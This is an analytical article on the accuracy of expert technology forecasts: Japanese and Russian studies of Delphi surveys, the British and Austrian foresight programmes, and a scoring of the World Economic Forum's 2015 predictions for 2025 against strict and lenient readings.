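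Researchers at HSE University in Moscow checked the Japanese forecasts for transportation, one of the weakest fields (Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*). They took 167 topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, ranging from high-speed rail to self-driving vehicles, which gave 647 observations. Only about 25% of the forecasts were accurate, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. Forecasts for aviation and rail were the least accurate.

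The team found that forecasts were much more accurate for technologies in early research, and for those already spreading, than for those just entering practical use or going through their first improvements. Sukharev suggests that at this middle stage experts have to guess which of several similar products will win in the market, such as battery or hydrogen cars. The failed forecasts for gyroscopes and memory cards in the communications field are the same kind of mistake. Kulakova, another of the researchers, points to transport infrastructure such as railways and airports, which lasts for decades and so slows the adoption of anything new.

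The 25% and the 70% can both be right, since they measure different things in different sets of forecasts. The 25% is for transport, one of the two fields with the lowest rates in the Japanese reviews, so it should fall below the average under any rule. The 70% also includes forecasts that came true only in part. Without them, the rate for the 1992 survey was only 10% in 2009. The Russian team's 25% is higher, but the team checked later, when more technologies had arrived. If, for example, 25 out of 100 transport topics happened as described, 30 happened in part and 45 did not happen, one reviewer would report 25% and another 55%. Higher rates in health and environment could easily raise the second figure to 70% for the survey as a whole.

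The two rates also use different units, since the Japanese reviewers counted topics and the Russian team had about four observations per topic. Organisers tend to ask again about technologies that haven't arrived, and each repeated forecast can be wrong again. Traffic control, for example, appeared in all five surveys from 1971 to 1992, and reviewers gave partial credit to one version. That is one success in five if partial credit counts as success, and none if it doesn't.

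HSE University's summary doesn't define exactly what counts as an accurate forecast, though it equates 25% accuracy with three in four forecasts not coming true. If a forecast had to come true by its median date, 25% is well below the 50% or so expected from well-judged forecasts, and the transport experts' dates were clearly too early. If the team only checked whether the technology existed at the time of the review, the rate reflects how ambitious the topics were more than how accurate the dates were.

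### The second round did not help

A Delphi survey is meant to improve on a single questionnaire, and the Russian study is one of the few to test whether it does, using real technologies over decades. First-round forecasts were accurate 26.4% of the time and second-round forecasts 23.4%. Maibakh argues that feedback between rounds pushes people to conform and suppresses unusual answers that may be right.

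The gap of three percentage points is too small to show that a second round makes forecasts less accurate. If the 647 observations split about evenly between the rounds, the gap amounts to roughly ten forecasts, and chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. The second round also brought no visible gain. RAND's test had the same result with almanac questions, whose answers researchers could check at once. Since two such different tests agree, it seems unlikely that a second round improves dates by much, although transport may be unusual, and nobody has published the same comparison for medicine or computing.

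Researchers disagree about whether a second survey round brings experts' answers closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba found that answers in the 2015 survey did narrow, typically to a range of around five years, and that they narrowed most for practical use in society and for distant dates. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, compared the two rounds of five national surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia and found that in most cases answers varied more in the second round. Experts' ratings of the topics' importance also shifted systematically between rounds.

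Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. Yokoo and Koshiba found that only the forecast dates changed noticeably in the second round, while Sokolov and colleagues focused mainly on importance. The measures may also differ. Sokolov and colleagues used variance, which rises sharply if a few people give extreme answers, while the range of the middle half of answers leaves them out.

NISTEP has changed its position on whether to ask experts the same questions more than once. Its main analysis of the 2015 survey used first-round answers because it wanted to see the full variety of opinion. Yokoo and Koshiba then recommended repeat rounds mainly for uncertain, emerging topics, with fewer questions to answer. NISTEP went back to two rounds in 2019.

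### What the lists contained and what they missed

These rates don't cover technologies that the panels never listed. The Japanese experts anticipated network services well. In 1971 they expected a worldwide system for booking transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databases by 1987. In 1987 they expected people all over the country to trade second-hand goods through a network by 1994. They never mentioned the internet by name, but Yokoo points out that many of its services appear in every survey. They were less accurate about dates. Yahoo opened its Japanese auction site in 1999, so the forecast for second-hand trading was at least five years too early.

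The number of topics on artificial intelligence rose and fell across the surveys. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched all twelve surveys, about 10,000 topics, for "AI" or the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. They found the following numbers of topics.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
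|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that mention AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The surveys before 1987 had none. Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to waves of enthusiasm for AI that began around 1980 and 2010, with a delay because organisers choose the topics a few years before they publish the results. No topic in the 2010 survey used either term, although 76 were on information technology. Two years later a neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom.

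A keyword search misses some relevant topics, such as those on robots or translation that don't use the search terms. Still, the 135 experts who drew up the 2010 list had evidently stopped thinking of AI as something to forecast. They came from universities, industry and research institutes, and were told to look 30 years ahead.

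## National foresight panels in Britain and Austria

The British government launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994, modelled partly on Japan's surveys. Ministers wanted the results to influence state research spending, and many of the participating experts worked in fields that stood to gain. Austria ran a smaller programme from 1996 to 1998. Researchers later judged the experts too optimistic in both countries, in Britain by comparing forecasts with what happened and in Austria by comparing groups of experts with one another.

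### Britain's fifteen panels

A British advisory council drew up a plan for a national foresight exercise in 1986, according to Rader's *2nd United Kingdom Foresight Cycle 1999* (2003). The government dropped the plan after being advised that industry should do such work itself, but industry did not. Ministers revived the idea in a 1993 white paper and gave the job to the new Office of Science and Technology. They thought Britain had to choose priorities because it carried out only about 5% of the world's science.

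The office set up fifteen panels, each covering a sector such as chemicals, energy, transport or financial services. Members came from companies, universities and government departments, and the chairs were typically research directors of major companies. The panels had less than a year to report. They reviewed markets and technologies and held workshops around the country, and the office required each to use a Delphi survey. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997) gives two of the statements respondents had to judge. One was that systems for recognising continuous handwriting would get more than 99% of words right, and the other was that "intelligent" road crossings would be widely used to help traffic flow. About 10,000 people filled in questionnaires, attended workshops or answered enquiries.

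The panels made 360 recommendations, and a steering group under the government's chief scientific adviser picked out 27 priority themes that cut across the sectors. In May 1995 the government launched the Foresight Challenge, a fund of £40 million over three years for joint projects between industry and researchers on the priority subjects. The first round drew more than 500 applications, and the fund could pay for 24. LINK, an older joint research scheme, switched entirely to foresight priorities and started 15 projects with £67.5 million of public money.

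The effect on the research councils, which give grants to scientists, is less clear. The Office of Science and Technology said it was large, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology thought that most of the spending cited as evidence would have happened anyway. But the Parliamentary Office also found that nanotechnology's absence from the lists looked like a fatal handicap when researchers competed for support.

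### What had happened by 2006

Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, checked the Delphi statements of three of the fifteen panels. Respondents had expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, roughly ten years after the survey. By 2006 only a fraction had.

Even if the median dates were well judged, about half of the technologies would arrive late, so some shortfall was to be expected. But about a third of the whole list should still have come true by 2004, and somewhat more by 2006. "Only a fraction" suggests that fewer did, and that the dates were therefore too early.

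The fairest Japanese figure for comparison is the share of topics fully realised after a little under 20 years, which was between 10% and 28%, rather than the usual 70%. British and Japanese experts may therefore have been about equally accurate. The comparison is rough, because the British statements had only about twelve years to come true and the sample covers only three of the fifteen panels.

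Brandes's explanation was that experts were too optimistic about the short term and had a reason to promote their own fields. He contrasted this with three rival explanations: that the panels were poor, that the statements were badly worded, and that the organisers had asked the wrong people.

There is some evidence that the panels worked poorly. *Technology Foresight* (1995), a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, criticised the timetable for forcing panels to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed their data. It also said that briefing was inadequate, and that members were so senior and meetings so frequent that the same people seldom attended two in a row. However, the dates came from the much larger group who answered the questionnaires. Haste could easily have led a panel to produce a poor list of statements, but it is harder to see how it would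 have made thousands of other people name years that were too early.

Wording could explain part of the shortfall. A reviewer can test a handwriting system against the 99% threshold, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether intelligent road crossings are in "widespread use", and a strict reading lowers the score. The Japanese reviewers also found topics about wide use hard to grade. However, the respondents read the same statements as the reviewer and could have given later dates to those that demanded a lot.

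The choice of respondents is hard to separate from Brandes's explanation. The British organisers found experts partly by co-nomination, in which people in a field name others they consider knowledgeable. This is a sensible way to find specialists, but it tends to collect people who know each other and whose work depends on the same technologies. If those people were too hopeful, the organisers did ask the wrong people, and the reason they were wrong is the one Brandes gives.

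### Reasons to give an early date

An expert who wants funding for a technology has a motive to say that it will arrive soon. A ministry is unlikely to favour a subject whose own specialists expect results in 30 years over one whose specialists expect them in eight. Respondents also risked very little by exaggerating, because their answers were anonymous and organisers of such surveys have rarely gone back to check them.

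Slides by Karlheinz Steinmüller, of the German consultancy Z_punkt, list ways people manipulate Delphi surveys. Experts who help write the list of survey items can promote some and keep others off it. In the first round, they can be deliberately too optimistic or pessimistic. In the second round, once they know the group's average, they can give a more extreme answer to pull it in the direction they want. Using the median limits the effect of this last tactic when only a few people try it, but offers no protection when most respondents work in the field and lean the same way.

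There is little direct evidence that this happened in Britain. The Royal Society wrote that it had "sufficient anecdotal evidence" of attempts to align panel findings with the interests of a single organisation, but that concerns the panels' conclusions, and the Delphi answers may have been more honest. The Foresight Challenge fund was launched only in May 1995, as the panels were reporting, so few respondents can have had it in mind. But the government had said from the start that the programme should influence public research funding, and anyone in a British laboratory would have understood that the results could affect their own.

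Sincere optimism would produce the same early dates as self-interest. People tend to go into a field because they think it will succeed, and someone who has seen a prototype work may underrate the years of testing, regulation and selling that come next. To tell optimism from self-interest, a researcher would need to compare experts' public answers with forecasts they made privately or for money. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese life scientists need grants too, yet they predicted that many of their technologies would arrive later than they did.

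### Austria's self-rated experts

The Austrian survey's answers can be compared by respondents' knowledge and employer. The Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences chose seven fields, including organic food, new materials, transport and medical technology for older people (Aichholzer, *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi*, 2002). In each field, a working group of 14 to 23 people wrote statements about innovations in which Austria might take the lead within 15 years. One was that biosensors would be developed to detect specific allergens in air or water and warn people with asthma. The institute sent the 271 statements to about 3,750 experts, of whom 1,638 answered the first round and 1,127 the second.

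Nobody had to name a year. For each statement, respondents gave four marks from 1 to 5, with 1 the best, as in Austrian schools:

- their own knowledge of the subject
- how innovative the idea was
- how important it was
- how likely it was to be realised in Austria within 15 years

Respondents also said whether the development was desirable, and whether Austria could lead in research, in putting it into practice in organisations and society, or in commercial use. The institute discarded answers from people who rated their own knowledge below the middle of the scale.

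Tichy, an economist who worked on the survey, used these self-ratings and those from a 1993 German survey to examine whether top experts answer differently from people who know a field less well. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy 2002, published in a journal in 2004) reports that the higher people rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. The difference was clearest on whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially.

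Tichy attributes this optimism to the experts' involvement in their subjects. Under this "insider hypothesis", insiders underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to adopt it. People in business have the most to gain from commercial success, so they should be the most optimistic about it. The optimism was also stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as new ways of running a service. This fits the hypothesis, because the technical work on these is mostly done and what remains is adoption, which Tichy thinks insiders misjudge. About half of the Austrian statements described something in general use.

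Tichy measured optimism against other respondents, not against outcomes. The Austrian answers could not yet be checked, because the 15 years they covered ran until about 2012. His data show that top experts were more optimistic than the rest, but not that they were wrong. They may have known of progress that others had not heard about, in which case the less expert respondents were too pessimistic. Business people may likewise know better than professors which products are close to sale. Brandes found that another group of experts named dates that were too early, which makes Tichy's reading more plausible, but those experts were judging different technologies.

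Some of the correlation between expertise and optimism may also have a simpler cause. Respondents rated their own knowledge and a statement's prospects one after the other on the same five-point scale, so people who tend to give high marks would look both expert and optimistic. This can't easily explain the answers on Austrian leadership, where the choice was yes or no and the business experts were still more hopeful.

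*Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft* (Tichy 2000), an earlier analysis of the Austrian answers, compares all respondents and not only the top experts. In this comparison the scientists, rather than business people, gave the more favourable answers on most questions. They rated their own knowledge higher, thought the ideas more innovative and more important, and saw better chances of leading in research. Business people were the most favourable about commercial use, and the remaining group, mainly administrators, rated the developments most desirable. Each group seems to have thought best of the part of the work it does itself. This pattern is arguably a better guide for a panel's organiser than a ranking of professions by optimism, because it suggests that the bias depends on the question.

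Tichy concluded that self-rating is a suitable way to pick experts, but that organisers should mix people with different levels of knowledge and different employers. The case for a mixture is weaker than it looks, because comparing respondents with each other can't show whether the average becomes more accurate when less expert people are added, only that it becomes less optimistic.

The 15 years are over, so anyone could now run the missing test of the forecasts against outcomes. Some of the answers look sensible in hindsight. Respondents rated the general use of combined solar cells and fuel cells for local energy supply as less likely than average, with a mean mark of 3.14 against 2.59 for all the statements, and such systems were not in general use by 2012. Other answers would be hard to grade. Respondents gave 2.56 to the general use of vaccines and selective therapies against tumours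 and degenerative diseases. By 2012 doctors were using several targeted cancer drugs but had no vaccine against Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. A reviewer would also have to decide what probability a mark of 2 represents, because the survey did not assign probabilities to its marks.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

Organisers and supporters of these programmes would say that Brandes applied the wrong test. The British programme had three official aims: to bring scientists, business and government into closer contact, to build a common understanding of markets and technologies, and to give broad guidance on research priorities. Predicting dates correctly was not one of them. Reviewers agreed that the programme had improved contacts. The Royal Society called this a real success, and Rader describes building networks as the programme's primary aim.

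The Austrian organisers went further and called their survey a decision Delphi, a form meant for developments that arise from countless small, uncoordinated decisions. Its inventor, whom Aichholzer quotes, wrote that in such a survey "reality is not predicted or described; it is made." The organisers recruited people who would make these decisions, and the survey was supposed to help them see what others intended and move in the same direction. Tichy (2001), in *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy*, describes the task as finding market niches that Austria might dominate.

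This is a good answer to anyone who uses Brandes's figures to call the British programme a failure. It doesn't make the dates any more accurate, though, and the Delphi survey that produced them seems to have done little for the programme's other aims. The Royal Society judged the survey "largely worthless" and not worth its cost, praised the workshops, and recommended abandoning the technique. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that the panels made little use of the results, although supporters said that individual companies had found them useful. The second British cycle, which began in 1999, had panels and workshops but no Delphi survey.

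Setting priorities depends on forecasts, even if nobody writes down a year. Officials who fund one technology over another assume that it can be made to work soon enough to matter. Experts who overrate their own fields on a questionnaire probably also do so in meetings, where the others know who they are and some may be competing for the same money. All fifteen panels declined to rank their final priorities. The steering group ranked its selected topics anyway, and the Royal Society warned funding agencies not to treat that ranking as definitive.

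If a survey is meant to get decision-makers to bring about what they describe, the share of its statements that come true is a fair measure of whether it worked. By that measure, a survey has not done well if only a fraction of its statements have come true two years after most were due.

According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Technologie – Delphi – Austria*, the results of the Austrian survey led directly to new support for cleaner production and for clusters of food companies. Most of the proposals that won funding under K plus, a new scheme for research centres shared by universities and firms, were in fields that the survey had marked as promising. But the experts had mainly favoured fields in which Austria was already strong, and strong fields tend to win such competitions anyway.

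## The World Economic Forum's 21 forecasts for 2025

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the annual Davos meeting, surveyed people in the information technology industry about 21 technological changes. It published the answers that September in *Deep Shift*, with a list of "Tipping Points Expected to Occur by 2025". Most of the items name a number or a definite event, and 2025 has passed, so they are easier to check than most older forecasts. On average, 77% of respondents expected each change by 2025, which implies that about 16 of the 21 would happen. Two happened on a strict reading, and nine on a generous one.

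### Who answered

The 18 members of the council behind the survey could list important technologies but had no common picture of the future, so they "decided to crowdsource the answer". Derek O'Halloran, who led the Forum's information technology team, gave this account in the World Economic Forum's *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity*.

According to O'Halloran, the 816 respondents included young people and academics as well as executives and industry experts, and ranged in age from their teens to their seventies. He thought the most interesting result was that people gave much the same answers whatever their continent, age, sex or education.

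This makes it doubtful that expertise contributed much. If a teenager and a senior executive give the same date for driverless cars, both probably picked it up from public discussion. Many of the items, such as liver transplants, company audits and national censuses, also lay outside the respondents' industry.

The World Economic Forum printed the survey results alongside several of the many hopeful forecasts circulating in 2015. One was that more than 50 billion devices would be online by 2020, but the actual number was less than half that. In another, the research firm Gartner expected annual sales of smartwatches and similar bands to rise from about 70 million to 514 million in five years. Actual sales were also less than half the forecast.

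### Two summaries of the same answers

The Forum's staff calculated an average year from the answers, leaving out everyone who had answered "never". They also calculated the share of people who had chosen ten years or less, meaning 2025 at the latest.

The average year can make respondents look more cautious than they were, because a few very late answers move an average a long way. For driverless cars making up 10% of all cars on US roads, the average year was 2026, although 78.2% of respondents expected this by 2025. Only 1% answered "never", so about 21% chose a date after 2025. If that group's answers averaged 20 to 25 years away, the other 78% must have averaged seven to nine years, or about 2022 to 2024.

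The average forecast for the first AI on a company's board of directors was also 2026, but only 45.2% of respondents expected it by 2025. Another 30.5% answered "never", so the average covers only the roughly 70% who thought it would happen.

The Forum's staff explained in an appendix that they could have given "never" an arbitrary value such as 50, but considered this less sound. The table shows what some of the dates would have been if "never" had counted as 50 years away, in 2065.

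| Item | Expected by 2025 | "Never" | Published average | Average with "never" as 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on a company board | 45.2% | 30.5% | 2026 | 2038 |
| 10% of world GDP on blockchains | 57.9% | 20.4% | 2027 | 2035 |
| Most home internet traffic for appliances | 69.9% | 18.6% | 2024 | 2032 |
| More trips by car sharing than by private car | 67.2% | 12.4% | 2025 | 2030 |
| Unlimited free storage for 90% of people | 91.0% | 8.2% | 2018 | 2022 |
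| Driverless cars 10% of US cars | 78.2% | 1.0% | 2026 | 2026 |

The staff were right that 50 is arbitrary, but leaving out people who answered "never" was also a choice, and it moved the date for the AI board member by 12 years. A median that counted "never" as the latest answer, as RAND's did, would have avoided the problem. Only the AI board member would have had a median after 2025, because more than half of all respondents chose 2025 or earlier for every other item.

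It is unclear whether including the "never" answers would have made the dates more accurate. More than 12% of respondents answered "never" for five items: the first four in the table and a government collecting tax through a blockchain. Two of those five happened, but on a strict reading none of the other 16 did.

### Strict and lenient readings

On the strict reading, an item counts only if what the Forum described existed in full by the end of 2025. The lenient reading uses the most generous sensible meaning of the words, and also counts partial arrivals and things that had happened before the survey.

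Both readings take "people" and "the population" to mean the whole world's, though the lenient one leaves out young children. The World Economic Forum was not consistent about this, as its staff wrote that Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were closest to reaching the smartphone threshold, as if a single country could meet it. If one country were enough, there would have been almost nothing left to forecast, because nearly 90% of adults in some countries already used smartphones.

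### Internet, phones and free storage

On average, the respondents expected 90% of the world's people to be using the internet by 2024. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the share was 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026. About 16% of people are under ten, and even if none of them went online, users would have made up only 88% of everyone else in 2025.

The forecast that 90% of people would use smartphones by 2023 missed by more. ITU estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026), a compilation of industry statistics, reports that 70.4% of all people used one in October 2026. The share using smartphones must be lower.

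The panel's forecasts for free storage and internet access contradict each other. Nobody can use online storage without the internet, yet the average date for 90% of people having unlimited free storage was 2018, six years before the average date for 90% being online. In 2015 only 43% of the world was online, according to the Forum. The respondents probably took "90% of people" to mean people like themselves, and the storage forecast was already nearly true for software executives in 2015.

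The forecast of unlimited free storage has since become less true. Google began to offer unlimited free storage for photos in May 2015, two months after the survey, and stopped in June 2021. The Forum's staff had pointed out that the price of a gigabyte fell about tenfold every five years. But people also stored far more each year, so unlimited storage still cost money to provide.

The forecast that 80% of people would have a digital presence on the internet is the closest of the four. DataReportal counts 5.81 billion active social media identities, equal to 69.9% of the world's population. About a fifth of people are under 13, the usual minimum age for an account, and the identities equal about 88% of people 13 and older. Some people have several accounts, but the forecast passes on the lenient reading if fewer than about one in ten identities is a duplicate.

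### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The United States had 289 million cars and other light vehicles in use, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), so Waymo's share is about 0.0016%. Reaching the forecast of 10% would take 28.9 million driverless vehicles, more than 6,000 times as many as Waymo has.

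Other companies also run driverless cars, and nobody has published a reliable total, but their cars can't change the verdict because Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, calls Waymo the clear leader in the country. Excluding pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles from "cars" also helps the forecast little. S&P Global Mobility counts fewer than 100 million passenger cars under that definition, and 10% of those would still be about 2,000 times Waymo's fleet.

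Cars that steer themselves while a human driver watches the road are far more common, but they don't count under the lenient reading because they are not driverless.

The respondents could have seen in 2015 that this forecast was nearly impossible. Americans register about 16 million new vehicles a year, and the average vehicle on the road is 12.8 years old. Carmakers would have had to sell only driverless vehicles for almost two years to put 28.9 million of them on the road, and in March 2015 nobody sold one. Even if the technology had worked perfectly by 2020, carmakers would have had to switch a large part of their production to it at once.

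DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If Waymo kept multiplying its fleet by five every 14 months, its cars would make up 10% of American vehicles in about 2033. No carmaker has grown that fast from such a size, so the real date is likely to be later. The respondents' average date was therefore too early by at least seven years and probably many more.

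### All 21 items

The table orders the forecasts by the share of respondents who expected them by 2025. Good statistics exist for only a few of them, and figures without a named source are rough. "First" marks a forecast of first use, and "wide" a forecast of wide use.

| Item | Kind | Expected by 2025 | Average date | Best figure or example | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | Wide | 91.2% | 2022 | Connected garments are rare, but makers sell over 500 million watches, earphones and other wearables a year | Miss | Hit |
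| 90% of people have unlimited free storage, paid for by advertising | Wide | 91.0% | 2018 | At most the 74% who were online in 2025, according to ITU | Miss | Miss |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | Wide | 89.2% | 2022 | Perhaps 100 to 300 billion, including those in phones | Miss | Miss |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | First | 86.5% | 2021 | Robots have prepared doses in a San Francisco hospital since 2011 | Miss | Hit |
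| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | Wide | 85.5% | 2023 | Under 1%: people buy millions of smart glasses a year, but billions wear glasses | Miss | Miss |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | Wide | 84.4% | 2023 | DataReportal: social media identities equal to 69.9% of people in 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| First 3D-printed car in production | First | 84.1% | 2022 | An American sports car with a largely printed chassis, built in small numbers | Miss | Hit |
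| First government to replace its census with big-data sources | First | 82.9% | 2023 | Denmark's 1981 census used only government registers | Miss | Hit |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | First | 81.7% | 2023 | None | Miss | Miss |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | Wide | 81.1% | 2025 | The whole 3D-printing industry is about 0.1% of world manufacturing | Miss | Miss |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | Wide | 80.7% | 2023 | DataReportal: 70.4% used any mobile phone in 2026 | Miss | Miss |
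| 90% of the population have regular internet access | Wide | 78.8% | 2024 | ITU: 74% in 2025, 76% in 2026 | Miss | Miss |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | Wide | 78.2% | 2026 | Rivers: 4,488 Waymo vehicles, or 0.0016% of the total | Miss | Miss |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | First | 76.4% | 2024 | None, though Korean surgeons transplanted a printed windpipe in 2023 | Miss | Miss |
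| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | Wide | 75.4% | 2025 | Large audit firms use AI tools widely, but people run and sign the audits | Miss | Hit |
| First tax collected by a government via a blockchain | First | 73.1% | 2023 | Ohio accepted business taxes in bitcoin from 2018 | Hit | Hit |
| Over 50% of home internet traffic is for appliances and devices | Wide | 69.9% | 2024 | Video alone makes up more than half of traffic | Miss | Miss |
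| More trips by car sharing than in private cars, worldwide | Wide | 67.2% | 2025 | Uber had about 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, while Americans alone make over 200 billion a year in private vehicles | Miss | Miss |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | First | 63.7% | 2026 | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, has none | Miss | Hit |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | Wide | 57.9% | 2027 | All cryptocurrencies were worth about 2.6% of world GDP at the end of 2025 | Miss | Miss |
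| First AI on a company's board of directors | First | 45.2% | 2026 | Kazakhstan's state investment fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in 2025 | Hit | Hit |

The first-use and wide-use forecasts did very differently.

| Kind | Items | Average share expecting it by 2025 | Strict hits | Lenient hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-use | 8 | 74% | 2 | 6 |
| Wide-use | 13 | 79% | 0 | 3 |

The respondents were slightly more confident about wide use than about first uses, so they seem to have missed that first uses are easier to achieve. The Forum's staff defined a tipping point as the moment when a technology reaches mainstream society, which fits the 13 wide-use items but hardly fits a first use, such as a single robot in a pharmacy.

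The verdicts are the same with a deadline of December 2026 instead of 2025, which may be fairer to the four items with average dates of 2026 or 2027.

### Firsts that had already happened

Four of the six first-use items that pass on the lenient reading had arguably happened before anyone answered the survey:

- A hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, opened a pharmacy in 2011 where robots pick and pack individual doses.
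- Denmark carried out its 1981 census entirely from government registers, without sending out forms. Several other countries followed.
- Thimphu had more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights long before 2015. Police officers direct the traffic.
- Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL would have a vote on its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, and the law did not recognise it as a director.

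Respondents could answer "it has already happened", but the average dates for these items ran from 2021 to 2026, so few can have chosen that answer. The rest either had not heard of the examples or had something more advanced in mind. The panel's date of 2023 was 42 years too late if the Danish census counts. If a population register is not "big data", no government had done what the panel expected, and the date was too early. The pharmacist item has the same problem. A lenient reviewer can record both items as successes, but their dates are inaccurate under either interpretation.

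An event closer to the wording of the board item came in October 2025, when Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. Lawyers might question whether a program can be a director, but the item seems to describe a seat and a vote. The panel's average date of 2026 was one year off, although more than half of its members had not expected this by 2025.

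The tax item also came true five years before the panel's average date, when Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin in November 2018. Only a handful of businesses used the service, and the state closed it within a year. A very strict reviewer might not count Ohio, because a payment company converted the bitcoin into dollars and the state never took the coins itself. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and accepted it for taxes.

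Whether the car forecast came true depends on what counts as printed and as production. Local Motors, an American firm, printed most of a small car at a Chicago trade show in 2014 but never sold it. Czinger, a Californian company, has since offered a sports car with a largely printed metal chassis, in a planned run of 80. No company mass-produces a car that is mostly printed.

### Wide-use items that depend on the wording

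All three lenient hits among the wide-use items depend on loose wording. The World Economic Forum gave the Apple Watch as an example of connected clothing, so smartwatches arguably count. But perhaps half a billion people, about 6% of the world, wear a smartwatch or fitness band. The connected-clothing forecast passes its 10% threshold only if wireless earphones count too, but they aren't clothes, and most connect to a phone rather than to the internet.

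The forecast that AI would perform 30% of corporate audits is too vague to score with confidence. An auditor's software may check every transaction in a company's books while people decide what to examine and sign the opinion. The share is probably well above 30% if "performed by AI" means that AI does some of the work, and close to zero if it means that AI does the whole audit. Nobody counts the cases in between, which are the ones that matter for accountants' jobs.

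The forecast that 10% of world GDP would be stored on blockchains is unclear, because GDP is a year's output and can't be stored. The Forum's staff seem to have meant that assets on blockchains would be worth 10% of GDP, since they compared that figure with the total value of bitcoin. They put bitcoin's value at around $20 billion, or 0.025% of GDP. At March 2015 prices, all bitcoins were worth less than $4 billion, so their estimate was about five times too high. Cryptocurrencies were worth about $3 trillion at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the 10% threshold.

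The sensor forecast is also vague, but it is wrong on any sensible count. DataReportal reports 7.68 billion smartphones in use. To reach a trillion sensors from phones alone, each would need about 130, and a typical phone has perhaps 15 or 20.

A simple tally of misses also hides how much they differ in size. Internet access reached 74% against a threshold of 90%, so that forecast was wrong by several years. 3D-printed consumer goods are at roughly a fiftieth of their threshold, and driverless cars at less than a six-thousandth. A business planned around the driverless car forecast would have been hurt far more than one planned around the internet forecast.

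### Whether agreement helped

A reader might reasonably think an item more likely to happen if many respondents expect it. Splitting the 21 items into three equal groups by the share of respondents who expected them by 2025 gives this result.

| Group | Range of shares | Strict hits | Lenient hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 84.1–91.2% | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Middle | 76.4–82.9% | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
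| Least agreement | 45.2–75.4% | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

There is no sign that forecasts with wider agreement were more accurate. On the lenient reading, an average of 76% of respondents had expected the hits by 2025, against 78% for the misses. On the strict reading, respondents doubted the two hits more than most items, and one of them was the only item that most respondents did not expect by 2025. Two hits are too few to show that wider agreement meant lower accuracy, and most of the shares are too close together to separate good forecasts from bad ones well.

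Almost the same share of respondents expected the forecasts for internet access (78.8%) and driverless cars (78.2%) to come true by 2025. The internet forecast was a near miss, while the driverless car forecast was wrong by a factor of thousands. The panel's answers did not reflect this difference, although anyone could have looked up that 43% of the world was already online and that no driverless cars were on sale.

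Treating each share as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.59 on the strict reading and 0.39 on the lenient one, both worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. This comparison is a bit unfair to the respondents, because nobody asked them for probabilities. If everyone thought an item was 60% likely by 2025, everyone would choose a date before 2025 and the published share would be 100%. The Forum's format turned mild expectations into near certainty, so a share of 80% does not mean an 80% chance.

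### An objection from 2015

Some readers doubted the list as soon as it appeared. In *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology*, Sammartino argued that the panel had considered what technology could do but ignored what people had reasons to do. He also thought the definitions were careless, and pointed out that hundreds of cities already had no traffic lights.

His argument about incentives explains several of the misses. He wrote that a robot would not take over pharmacists' role because they have no reason to replace themselves and have strong lobbyists. He compared the forecast that 5% of consumer products would be 3D printed within ten years with the growth of online shopping, which was still only 7% of American retail after more than 20 years of the web. Shopping online is a much smaller change of habit than printing one's own goods. The comparison was a useful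 check because it used the known speed of a similar change, and it suggested that the forecast was far too high.

He was also right about the 3D-printed car, at least for mass production, and about home internet traffic, where he expected appliances to send little data compared with people. He expected some company to put an AI on its board, mainly for publicity, which fairly describes the Hong Kong case.

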